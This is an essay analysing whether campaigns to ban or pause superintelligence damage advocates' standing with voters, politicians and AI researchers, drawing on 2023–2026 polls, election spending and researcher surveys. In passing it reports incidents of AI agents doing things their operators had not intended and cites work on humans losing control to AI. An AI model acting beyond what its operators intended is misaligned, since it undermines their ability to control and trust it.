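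Other pollsters found that between half and 71% of respondents thought AI was moving too fast. Blue Rose Research (2026), which does a lot of work for Democrats, found 57% in March. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports the 71%, from an Economist/YouGov poll in May. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports that half of voters held this view in a September poll for a new group founded by Alex Bores, a former congressional candidate whom the AI industry had spent heavily to defeat. Opinion can appear to rise or fall sharply depending on which two polls are compared, so comparisons are only worth much when the same pollster repeats the same question.

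### Party gaps

Polarization would be one of the more lasting costs of ban advocacy, but polls so far show little partisan division over the policies themselves. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats, 70% of independents and 63% of Republicans supported the Sanders and Casar proposal. In the AI Policy Institute survey, the two parties were one point apart on whether companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI, and five points apart on choosing standards over a ban. Napolitan News Service found Republicans slightly more worried than Democrats about light regulation, by 48% to 42%.

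The gap between the parties is wider on the pace of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast. *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, found that 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans put safety ahead of innovation. The gap was much wider when the question mentioned the president, with 4% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approving of Trump's handling of AI policy. Voters therefore seem to divide by party more over politicians than over AI safety. If that is right, a ban will divide the parties more as voters come to think of it as Bernie Sanders's idea, and a poll question that named Sanders might already show a gap of more than nine points.

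Neither party has a consistent lead on AI yet. Quinnipiac University's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026) found that 42% of voters thought Democrats would handle AI better and 29% thought Republicans would. Republicans had a small lead in a *New York Times*/Siena poll two weeks earlier, according to Rothschild's *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). AP-NORC found that 23% trusted Democrats, 21% trusted Republicans and 39% trusted neither. Many of those who picked a party in the other two polls may have done so only to give an answer. This is fairly good news for all safety advocates, because voters don't yet know which position their party is supposed to take.

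### How much voters care

A senator can safely ignore a policy that 68% of voters support if none of them will base their vote on it. In the poll for Bores's group, AI came last among 13 issues that 1,502 registered voters said they cared about. Blue Rose Research's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, & Pollution* (2026) ranked it 30th of 40 issues in March. Respondents repeatedly picked the most important issue from a short list, so they couldn't call every issue important, as people can when they rate issues one at a time. Blue Rose also found that AI was rising in importance faster than any other issue it tracked.

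*Polling as Propaganda* (2026), by the technology policy think tank ITIF, dismisses another Blue Rose report from the same month as a Democratic messaging document, noting that the report's last slide is about which AI messages increase support for Democrats. This is a good reason to be careful with Blue Rose's findings on how AI affects people's lives, but a weaker reason to doubt the ranking, since putting AI in 30th place does little to help Democrats who hope to campaign on it.

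People show more concern about AI when pollsters ask about it directly. Quinnipiac University found that 71% of voters preferred candidates who supported stricter AI guardrails, though other issues may still decide their votes. In Britain, 88% of people listed the cost of living as an important issue in the Office for National Statistics survey.

A dramatic demand might not make people care more about AI, although campaigners could reasonably hope it would. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence for this, from a preregistered experiment with 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy. Participants read competing political arguments about the economic effects of AI and automation. The arguments changed their policy preferences in the expected directions, but made them less willing to take political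 action and less supportive of the most extreme petitions. Perhaps people who hear politicians fight over a confusing new technology conclude that they should stay out of it. However, the arguments were about jobs and money, and a threat to everyone's life might affect people differently.

The messages consultants recommend also suggest that a ban isn't the easiest way to get attention. After testing messages in August 2026, Engagious (2026) suggested that speakers begin with jobs, data centres and harm to children, then describe the Hugging Face hack, and only later discuss AI as a threat to humanity by itself. The script ends with tests, incident reports, an off switch and export controls, but no ban. The order makes sense given what voters care about. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that protecting workers matters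 to roughly eight in ten Americans, about as many as keeping AI under human control.

AI may become a more important political issue whatever campaigners do, and 74% of voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey expected it to. The Argument compares the situation with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Polls showed that the decision would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. An AI disaster could similarly hurt politicians who had ignored a quiet majority. It is less clear whether the movement would benefit. In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht expects AI politics to be "about politics, not AI", and doubts that getting Sanders to talk about AI safety is the victory it appears to be.

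### What voters think of the campaigners

These polls can't show that campaigning caused the opinions they measured. Verasight found 67% support for a pause two months before FLI launched its Statement and a year before the Sanders and Casar bill, so neither created that majority. The polls also can't rule out that campaigning reduced support. AI became much more capable and visibly harder to contain over the year, so support might have been expected to grow, and perhaps it would have grown more without demands for a ban. Opposition was 16% in Verasight's poll and 25% in Data for Progress's, while the undecided share fell from 17% to about 7%. That could be the start of a backlash, but likely voters tend to have firmer opinions than other adults, and a permanent prohibition is a bigger demand than a pause.

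The polls also don't measure whether people think less of a group for demanding a ban, though they make a severe loss of support seem less likely. The animal rights group that lost so much support for its radical demand wanted something most people probably find outlandish, whereas a group that wants to prohibit superintelligence until it is safe agrees with most of the public. Voters may still find its members strange, since people can approve of a policy and dislike its loudest supporters.

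The closest polling on trust in the advocates is a question in FLI's 2025 survey about whom people trust for guidance on AI safety. Respondents trusted university researchers most, and other trusted sources included international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. MIRI's staff might count as non-profit researchers, but PauseAI protesters probably wouldn't. One in five respondents trusted nobody, rising to 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects. This is a problem for campaigners because these are the people they most need to recruit.

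AI companies start from a worse position than campaigners. Only 9% of Britons in the YouGov poll trusted technology executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation. When an executive and a campaigner disagree about a ban, the public is likely to at least listen to the campaigner.

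## Why politicians resist a ban that polls well

About two-thirds of Americans support a ban or pause when a pollster offers no alternative, but President Trump and the British government both reject one, and party leaders in Congress are working on other things. A politician might refuse a ban because they object to the policy itself, dislike any AI regulation, or distrust the people asking for it. Only the last is a loss of credibility, so this resistance alone doesn't prove that the demand alienates politicians, as critics of ban advocacy could claim.

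### Positions in late 2026

Trump is the firmest opponent of a ban. In September he promised to keep racing for global leadership, according to Datoc's *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence* (2026). Days later he said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared warnings about AI to "hoaxes" such as global warming, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He accepts some voluntary oversight. An executive order set up voluntary evaluations of frontier models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Scripps News' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on 29 September Trump announced an accord in which AI companies agreed to police themselves, with internal and external reviews.

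House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, told reporters that "we cannot have a moratorium" and that companies could regulate themselves, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). Senate Republican leader John Thune is more open to rules. He and Democrat Amy Klobuchar want to require companies to test for catastrophic risks and report them, according to Basu's *Washington's AI paralysis* (2026).

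Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. Their plans include independent testing of advanced models, clearer liability for harm, and protection from rising electricity costs, but AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) mentions no plan for a ban. Trump could veto any of these bills, and an override requires a two-thirds vote in both chambers. If the bills are unlikely to become law anyway, Democratic leaders could propose a ban just to please voters, but they apparently think testing and liability are a better message.

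In Britain the disagreement is between ministers and other lawmakers. More than 125 lawmakers have signed ControlAI's statement, which asks for binding regulation. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers went further and asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Alex Sobel's bill to ban superintelligence. The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). Burnham has since called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). That principle is compatible with a ban, but doesn't commit Britain to one. A backbencher (an MP with no government post) risks very little by signing a letter, whereas a minister who supported a ban would have to write it, enforce it and defend it to investors.

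### Few people vote on superintelligence

Politicians may ignore public support for a ban because the issue decides few votes. House Democrats plan to begin their majority with healthcare and the Iran war, according to ABC News' *House Democrats will start their majority focused on boosting healthcare* (2026). Several Republican senators told Roll Call that their policy lunch on 15 September didn't cover AI regulation in any depth, although AI companies had just issued dire warnings.

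PauseAI describes a similar problem in Europe. At a conference it held at the European Parliament, a member agreed with its position but asked for more public support before acting. PauseAI had an interest in this story, since it told it while asking donors to fund work on building that support. The story is still plausible, because a legislator can know that most voters like a policy and that none of them has ever written in about it.

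The 2026 elections complicate this explanation. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that anger about data centres helped shape key races. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. But a senator can respond to that anger without mentioning superintelligence. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named protecting consumers from higher energy costs as a priority.

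Low salience better explains why politicians ignore a ban than why they oppose one. Johnson could have avoided the subject, but he went on national television and rejected a moratorium. A politician who does that probably has a reason other than low salience.

### China

Johnson's reason was that America would "lose our edge to China". This is a serious objection to a ban in one country, but a weaker one to the treaties that MIRI and PauseAI want. Trump seems opposed to a treaty too. Just after a three-day summit with Xi Jinping, he said he would "rather not integrate" with China on AI because America was so far ahead.

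China's public statements leave its position unclear. Stanisland Magazine's *AI Bill* (2026) quotes Xi as believing that AI will "always remain under human control". It also quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson, who responded to a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by complaining that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" disrupt global AI governance. Neither Xi nor the spokesperson offered to stop anything, and a government that is sure AI will remain under control has little reason to ban it, though campaigners could reasonably see an opening for talks in these statements.

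Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to argue that self-interest could lead rival powers to accept a moratorium. In their model, each of two countries either races towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of a catastrophe that ruins both, or pauses to make development as safe as possible. A country that pauses is slower but can still win later. The best choice depends on how far ahead the leader is, how much more the winner gains than the loser, how certain both are about what it takes to build superintelligence, and how bad they think a catastrophe would be.

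A simplified version shows why the size of the lead matters. Let a safe victory be worth 1, a safe defeat 0 and a catastrophe −C. Suppose the rival has paused. A country that also pauses wins with probability p. If it races instead, it wins with probability q provided there is no catastrophe, so racing is worth 0.85q − 0.15C. It should keep pausing if:

C > (0.85q − p) ÷ 0.15

The chances of winning below are invented.

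| The country's position | Chance of winning if it pauses (p) | Chance of winning if it races (q) | It should keep pausing if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far ahead | 80% | 98% | 0.2 |
| Level | 50% | 90% | 1.8 |
| Far behind | 20% | 50% | 1.5 |

A country that is level with its rival gains the most by cheating on a pause, so it will keep to the pause only if it considers a catastrophe at least 1.8 times as bad as victory is good. Cheating is less tempting if losing is tolerable. If a safe defeat were worth half as much as victory, instead of nothing, that threshold would fall to about 0.4.

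Trump's boast therefore undermines his objection. If America leads by a lot, it would gain very little by racing against a China that had paused. But America would have to be sure that China had paused, because a country far behind has a strong incentive to race. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that verification is a practical problem but leave it out of their model. They also think the room for a moratorium currently looks limited, which is a notable concession because two of the seven work at FLI.

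None of this would persuade someone who thinks the danger is a hoax, because for that person C is close to zero and racing is the best choice in every row. Trump and Johnson probably do worry about competition with China, but both also doubt the danger, which would lead them to reject a ban even if China agreed to one.

### Growth and investment

Politicians also worry about the economy. Technology shares fell sharply two days after the midterms, partly because investors feared that the new Congress would slow AI development. Trump said the next day that he would work with states that "want to become RICH" by embracing AI. In Britain, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament in September that the country should not be one that "watches the next technological revolution happen elsewhere". His statement, *Artificial intelligence update* (2026), also described incidents over the summer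 in which AI agents did things their operators had not intended.

The share price evidence is weaker than it looks, because investors also worried that companies were spending too much on AI relative to expected returns. The economic objection also applies more to a pause on advanced AI than to a ban on superintelligence alone, which would leave existing products legal. But even the narrower ban could hurt share prices, because investors may be paying for future products.

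By mid-September the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google were all calling for a slower AI race, though they had a lot to lose. Their support should have made it easier for politicians to back some restraint without seeming hostile to business. But David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, answered that the companies could slow themselves down without using Washington to slow their competitors. A minister in a country that hopes to attract the next data centre may find the economic argument more compelling than Sacks did.

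### Drawing the line and enforcing it

Some politicians may doubt that anyone can write a workable ban. Johnson told NBC that he would call the House back for a vote "if we had the solution", but warned against rushing into rules that Congress did not yet understand.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the definition in the Sanders and Casar bill covers a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one capable of planning and carrying out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Developers would want to know in advance whether a new model met that definition, which nobody could determine without good tests. A ban would therefore need many of the evaluators that modest measures would pay for, which is an argument for passing those measures first.

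The word "superintelligence" has become harder to use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announces an executive order that replaces the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". If the new name catches on, a voter who hears about a ban on superintelligence could easily think it covers every chatbot.

Still, these doubts don't seem to be the main reason for the resistance. Congress often passes laws with vague terms and leaves an agency to define them, and the bill would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence that could do this. If the definition were the main obstacle, opponents would presumably suggest a better one. Trump has objected to slowing down at all, and Johnson has objected to the government forcing companies to slow down.

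### What the industry's money bought

The AI industry can also punish legislators through super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million to promote light regulation and national rules that would override state laws. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz are among its biggest donors. Its rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, so this was partly a fight between AI companies. Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic donated millions to a nonprofit linked to Public First on condition that nobody spent the money on elections. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

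The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries. Together, all AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats over the full election cycle. The table combines figures from Stan and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. Their figures sometimes differ slightly. For example, White's total for South Carolina is nearly $4.1 million.

| Race | Leading the Future | Safety-minded groups | Result |
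|---|---|---|---|
| New York 12th District, Democratic primary | Over $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham | None listed | Graham lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout in the general election | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado 8th District | None listed | $977,000 for Manny Rutinel in the primary, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Rutinel beat Evans |
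| Alabama 2nd District | None listed | $960,000 for Rhett Marques in the primary | Marques lost the general election |
| Nebraska, Senate | None listed | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts in the primary | Ricketts won |

These results are weak evidence of how much money can influence elections. Democrats had a very good year, and most Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, where its candidates would have won anyway. Even Bores's defeat is ambiguous, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

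Money may matter more as a threat. Bores co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, a modest measure, and became the target of an $8.1 million campaign. This gives legislators a reason to avoid any AI regulation, but less reason to prefer modest measures to a ban, since a modest measure was enough to attract the attack. Money also doesn't easily explain why Democrats, who have just won despite much of this spending, aren't planning a ban.

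One episode shows how readily donations enter political calculations. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) reports that a staffer for the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, built an AI program to follow lawmakers' posts. In September the program recommended hearings "rather than a bill" and suggested not repeating a former Anthropic researcher's warning because Anthropic had donated to Democrats. Jeffries's office says he didn't know about the program and never used its material, so the episode is not evidence about his motives.

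### Do politicians misread the voters?

Politicians may not know how popular regulation is. In *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites* (2018), David Broockman and Christopher Skovron compared what 3,765 state-level politicians believed their constituents wanted with what those constituents did want, using surveys on nine issues from 2012 and 2014. Politicians in both parties considerably overestimated how conservative their constituents were, and Republicans were further off. One likely cause is that Republican citizens were especially likely to contact legislators. In *Legislative Staff and Representation in Congress* (2019), Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found similar errors among senior congressional staff, with larger errors among those who relied more on business and conservative groups for information.

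The same thing could happen with AI, though neither study covered it. AI companies employ lobbyists, while most people who would like a pause have never contacted Congress about it. A congressional office could therefore hear mainly from people who want less regulation and conclude that voters want the same.

Misreading voters could explain Trump's position only if the error were very large, because hardly any voters in the AI Policy Institute's survey preferred no regulation to mandatory standards. The Democrats, who offer testing and liability instead of a ban, are reading the public quite well, because most of those voters also preferred standards to a ban. The gap between politicians and the public is therefore much wider on regulation in general than on a ban.

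### Is it the policy or the people?

Trump and Johnson resist nearly all binding rules, so their refusal to ban superintelligence shows little about what they think of the people proposing it. The Democratic leaders and British ministers accept other forms of AI regulation, or at least a principle of human control, which suggests that they object to the ban itself. None of them has publicly given the campaigners' character or judgment as the reason. But politicians don't always give their real reasons, and citing China is more polite than telling campaigners they aren't credible.

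Trump's talk of hoaxes is the strongest evidence of a credibility problem, because he is refusing to believe warnings about the danger. But he and his allies have been just as dismissive of company leaders, whom some of them accuse of exaggerating the danger to get favourable rules. That accusation is about profit, so it wouldn't go away if MIRI stopped asking for a ban. A ban campaign may still have affected how politicians hear milder requests. Amodei had asked the industry to "pace the frontier", and Johnson responded to the week's warnings by rejecting a moratorium. But others were asking for a moratorium at the time, so Johnson may not have mistaken Amodei's request for one.

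Who gives a warning seems to matter to some politicians. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally who ran for the Senate in Michigan, said that Amodei's warning had convinced him that "we must slow down development". Campaigners had given similar warnings for years. Rogers may have found a company's chief executive more credible than a protester, or may have noticed that voters in a swing state were getting nervous.

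There is very little direct evidence about what legislators think of AI safety groups beyond one advocate's informal questions to policymakers, so their public behavior may be more informative. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is co-sponsoring a bipartisan bill that would require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and she needs Republican votes for it. In September she spoke at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington that also featured Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, and said that her bill should "just be the start". She would probably have stayed away if she thought that being seen with supporters of a ban would sink her modest bill.

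## How ban advocacy affects safety researchers' standing among AI researchers

Legislators who can't judge a warning about AI will often ask someone who builds AI. If ban campaigns have made AI researchers think less of the people who study AI safety, the AI researchers' advice could lead legislators to reject an audit bill that few researchers would have opposed on its merits. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers took the safety problem seriously but were slightly more likely to want faster progress than slower. By late 2026, more than half of the researchers in a newer survey favoured slowing or stopping. Nobody seems to have measured whether the campaigns damaged safety researchers' careers.

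### What standing consists of

A safety researcher has high standing if colleagues cite her papers and want to write with her, universities hire her, AI companies let her test their models, and governments ask for her advice. Ban advocacy probably threatens jobs, access and invitations more than publications, and any damage should appear in those areas first. Reviewers at the main AI conferences usually don't see authors' names, so a good paper should get in whatever its author thinks about superintelligence, but hiring committees, companies and governments know whom they are choosing.

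Colleagues could turn against a ban advocate simply because a ban threatens their work. People who train large models for a living would find it hard not to take the prison sentences in the Sanders and Casar bill personally.

AI researchers could also hold a campaign's weaker arguments against a safety researcher who supports it. Hardin reports that when FLI launched its Statement on Superintelligence, its president, Max Tegmark, said that 95% of Americans did not want a race to superintelligence and that experts wanted a ban. In FLI's poll, 5% of Americans supported the status quo of unregulated development, so Tegmark's 95% seems to include everyone else, even people with no opinion. Plenty of experts also did not want a ban. AI researchers notice claims like these, and a safety researcher who signed the Statement may have to answer for them.

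If a safety researcher advocates an AI ban, her colleagues may suspect that her findings serve the campaign. But being open about her position could also help her, because colleagues can allow for it when they read her work. They might be less forgiving if they discovered it later. Support for a ban is also harder to dismiss as eccentric once the most respected people in the field have endorsed one.

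### Reactions to the 2023 letter

The pause letter drew criticism from researchers who otherwise agree on little. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written a well-known paper on the dangers of large language models, supported some of the letter's milder recommendations, such as watermarks for AI-generated content. But they thought fearmongering and hype about AI's power overshadowed those recommendations, and that the letter neglected people AI companies were already harming. Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun, prominent researchers who are much more optimistic about AI, argued in an online discussion that a six-month pause was a bad idea.

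The response from Gebru and her co-authors is better evidence than Ng and LeCun's that calling for a pause lost political support. Ng and LeCun would probably have opposed most of the letter anyway, whereas Gebru and her co-authors attacked it even though they wanted some of the same modest measures. However, they objected at least as much to its picture of superhuman AI as to the pause, so the letter might have annoyed them nearly as much without the pause.

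Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, signed the March 2023 open letter calling for a pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. That November, the British government chose him to chair an international scientific report on AI safety. His case shows that a famous professor can call for a pause and still advise ministers, but it is weak evidence that a doctoral student looking for a first job could do so safely.

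### What researchers said in surveys

In October 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading conferences and journals. About 15% of those contacted took part. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, in summer 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed came from only 4.3% of those invited. Tech Brew (2025) reports more answers from the same survey.

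*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) reports the smallest of these surveys, from 2025. Its 76 respondents were academics and industry professionals recruited through university mailing lists, social media and personal contacts, so there is no response rate.

| Survey | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Chance that future AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median of 5% or 10%, depending on the wording |
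| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Rate of global AI progress over the next five years that would make them most optimistic for humanity's future | 35% slower, 27% current speed, 39% faster |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | How much society should prioritise AI safety research | 70% said more than it does now |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2024 | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |
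| Tech Brew, on the same 2024 survey | Whether AI should be developed "as quickly as possible" | About 40% disagreed, 29% agreed |
| Loakman and Lin, 2025 | AI's present impact on society | 46% said negative |

None of these questions is about a legal pause or ban. The closest is the 2023 question about pace, in which researchers had to assume that any change in speed would affect all projects equally. Only 35% preferred slower progress, even though this assumption removes the objection that China would race ahead. Just 5% chose "much slower", the nearest option to a pause. A safety researcher who campaigned for a pause in 2023 was therefore probably well outside her profession's mainstream.

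Grace and colleagues presented AI researchers with Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of those asked, 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. The share who wanted safety research to have a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 70% in this survey.

The risk estimates are harder to reconcile with the answers on pace. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, but only 35% wanted slower progress. Some researchers evidently saw at least that much risk and still favored the current speed or faster. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) points out that almost nobody would board a plane with those odds, and reports that people outside the laboratories increasingly treat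 such numbers as a safety warning. Campaigners who quote researchers' estimates to the public may therefore be using them to support a conclusion that many of those researchers rejected.

The 2024 figure of 3.4% for existential risk can understate concern about it, because someone can think AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction and still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. O'Donovan and colleagues also sorted the answers into narrow categories. Another 4% named alignment and control, 2% advanced AI, 1.6% unspecified safety fears and 1% humans losing their agency or sense of meaning. One answer could belong to several categories, so these and existential risk together make up at most 12% of answers, compared with 10.6% for malicious use, the most common single worry.

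The same survey suggests that ban advocates face two audiences. About half of the researchers thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable. They were more likely than the rest to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%), but also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. The others were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10% versus 2%), and many of them probably regarded talk of superintelligence as part of that hype.

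### When colleagues suspect a campaign

The 2023 survey might have helped to measure this suspicion, but it became a target of it. Two funders of AI safety work, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, paid for the survey, and AI Impacts, a research group interested in existential risk, ran it. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggests that it may have been biased towards an alarmist view. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part. Another researcher, Tim van Erven, took part and regretted it. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise the survey partly because of who ran it and partly because it treats researchers as forecasters.

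Some of this criticism seems unfair. Grace and colleagues paid participants, limited what the invitations revealed about the subject, and found no sign that bias in who replied had much effect on the results. Only about 10% of participants said they had thought extensively about the social effects of smarter-than-human AI, so enthusiasts did not dominate the sample. The survey's leader complains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have made people underestimate how robust the survey is.

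The survey asked about extinction and made no demands, but colleagues still suspected the motives behind it. A safety researcher who avoids ban campaigns may face the same suspicion if her funding comes from the same sources, so staying silent about a ban protects her less than it seems to.

Campaigning in public may cause a separate problem, because AI researchers have little faith in the public's understanding. In 2023, 55% of those surveyed thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were largely or almost entirely due to misunderstandings of AI research. UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the full report on the 2024 survey, finds that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream", helping to decide how to use AI once researchers have developed it. A ban campaign instead asks the public to decide whether researchers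 should develop it at all.

### Researchers and the public

Surveys that ask AI researchers and the public the same question usually find researchers more positive about AI. In the 2024 survey, 9% of researchers thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the British public a year earlier. Less than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive impact on people's lives. These comparisons are rough because the researchers came from 92 countries. Loakman and Lin asked both groups in a single survey and found a similar gap: 46% of practitioners and 83% of the public said AI's present impact was negative. The 212 members of the public in their survey were also volunteers, and 30% of them worked in technology.

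In the closest comparison of views on pace, 29% of researchers wanted AI developed as quickly as possible, while 5% of Americans chose a similar option in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 poll. Unlike the poll's respondents, the researchers were asked whether they agreed with a statement, which tends to produce more agreement. But the gap is large enough to suggest that a ban that sounds ordinary to voters could have sounded radical to researchers.

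The two groups are much closer on harms and rules. Both ranked disinformation, the use of data without consent, and cybercrime as AI's top harms. Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that people who create AI systems should be held responsible for their real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey of 1,013 AI experts, which found that the experts shared the public's desire for more regulation, although they were more optimistic about the technology. A typical AI researcher is therefore likely to speak favourably to a legislator about incident reports or audits, even if she dismisses the idea of a ban.

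### Has the profession moved?

The newest survey suggests that support for slowing AI has grown among AI researchers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of those questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI. Sandle takes this as a sign that such unease has spread well beyond safety campaigners. In 2023, only 35% preferred slower progress. The questions and samples differed, so the size of the increase means little, but a rise would be unsurprising given how much more capable AI became in those three years.

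"Slowing or stopping" covers everything from a voluntary slowdown to a permanent ban. If researchers, like the Americans in the CBS News poll, prefer slowing to stopping, ban advocates are still a minority among them. But most researchers may now agree with a safety researcher who asks for a slowdown.

In 2025, Severin Field asked AI experts whether AGI should never be built, or should be built eventually but not soon, soon but not as fast as possible, or as fast as possible. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reproduces the question. Unlike most surveys, Field's survey separates "never" from "later". It doesn't measure support for a legal ban, because someone who would rather nobody built AGI might still oppose a government that tried to forbid it.

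AI that does AI research is one of the main dangers, and the researchers who know the most about it haven't reached a consensus. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes interviews with 25 leading researchers from frontier companies and universities, who were divided on the risks, the timing, and whether AI could improve itself in a runaway process. A ban advocate who tells them that the science is settled will lose credibility with some of them immediately.

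### Who signs, and who doesn't

The best-known researchers have also become more willing to sign. Hinton did not sign the pause letter. After leaving Google that spring, he told the *New York Times* that he had not wanted to criticise the company publicly until he had quit. In 2025 both he and Bengio signed FLI's Statement. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* names some of the other signatories. Celebrities may bring publicity, but they don't persuade engineers that the technical argument is sound, so the campaign depends heavily on people like Hinton to do that.

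Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed the one-sentence extinction statement in 2023, as did Altman and Amodei. None of them signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but all three run companies that are trying to build very powerful AI, so this is weak evidence of what other researchers think. Russell's response is better evidence, because he signed the Statement and then denied that it was a ban in the usual sense. He may only have wanted to be precise, but he may also have thought that the word "ban" would hurt his standing with colleagues.

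Some academics now use the word "ban" freely. In January 2026, an academic who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper about how humans could lose control to AI without a sudden takeover, called in an essay for an international ban on developing more powerful AI systems. The academic wrote that other measures may reduce the risk, "but not to an acceptable level" (Imagining the Digital Future, 2026).

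Employees of AI companies have more to lose than professors, and in September several of them endorsed the Sanders and Casar bill. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) names two. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, thought superintelligence could turn out very well or very badly, and said "we shouldn't be playing such games". Swante Scholz, who writes software at Google DeepMind but was not speaking for the company, thought the current path would most likely lead to an existential catastrophe.

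Chivers (2026) reports in *AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* that an Anthropic researcher had resigned earlier that month, warning that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing towards superintelligence. In November Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop.

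These people make it much harder to claim that only outsiders who don't understand the technology want a halt, although they include only two named employees out of thousands, and doubting that a model is safe to release is different from wanting a law against building it. What happens to the two employees is also worth watching. If Cerón Uribe and Scholz keep their jobs, their colleagues and their access to the best models, then supporting a ban does less professional harm than many safety researchers fear, and if they don't, other employees will notice.

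### Measuring the damage

Nobody appears to have separated the effect of ban advocacy on safety researchers' citations, conference papers or funding from the effects of other developments since 2023. AI advanced enormously in that time, which would have drawn students and donors to safety research without any campaign. The field's growth therefore does not show whether ban advocacy helped or hurt it.

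The pause letter and the extinction statement both published their signatories' names. Some people signed both, while others signed only the extinction statement, saying publicly that AI might kill everyone without joining the call for a pause. Comparing the two groups' standing among AI researchers would help critics of ban advocacy separate the reputational harm of demanding a drastic policy from that of describing a drastic danger.

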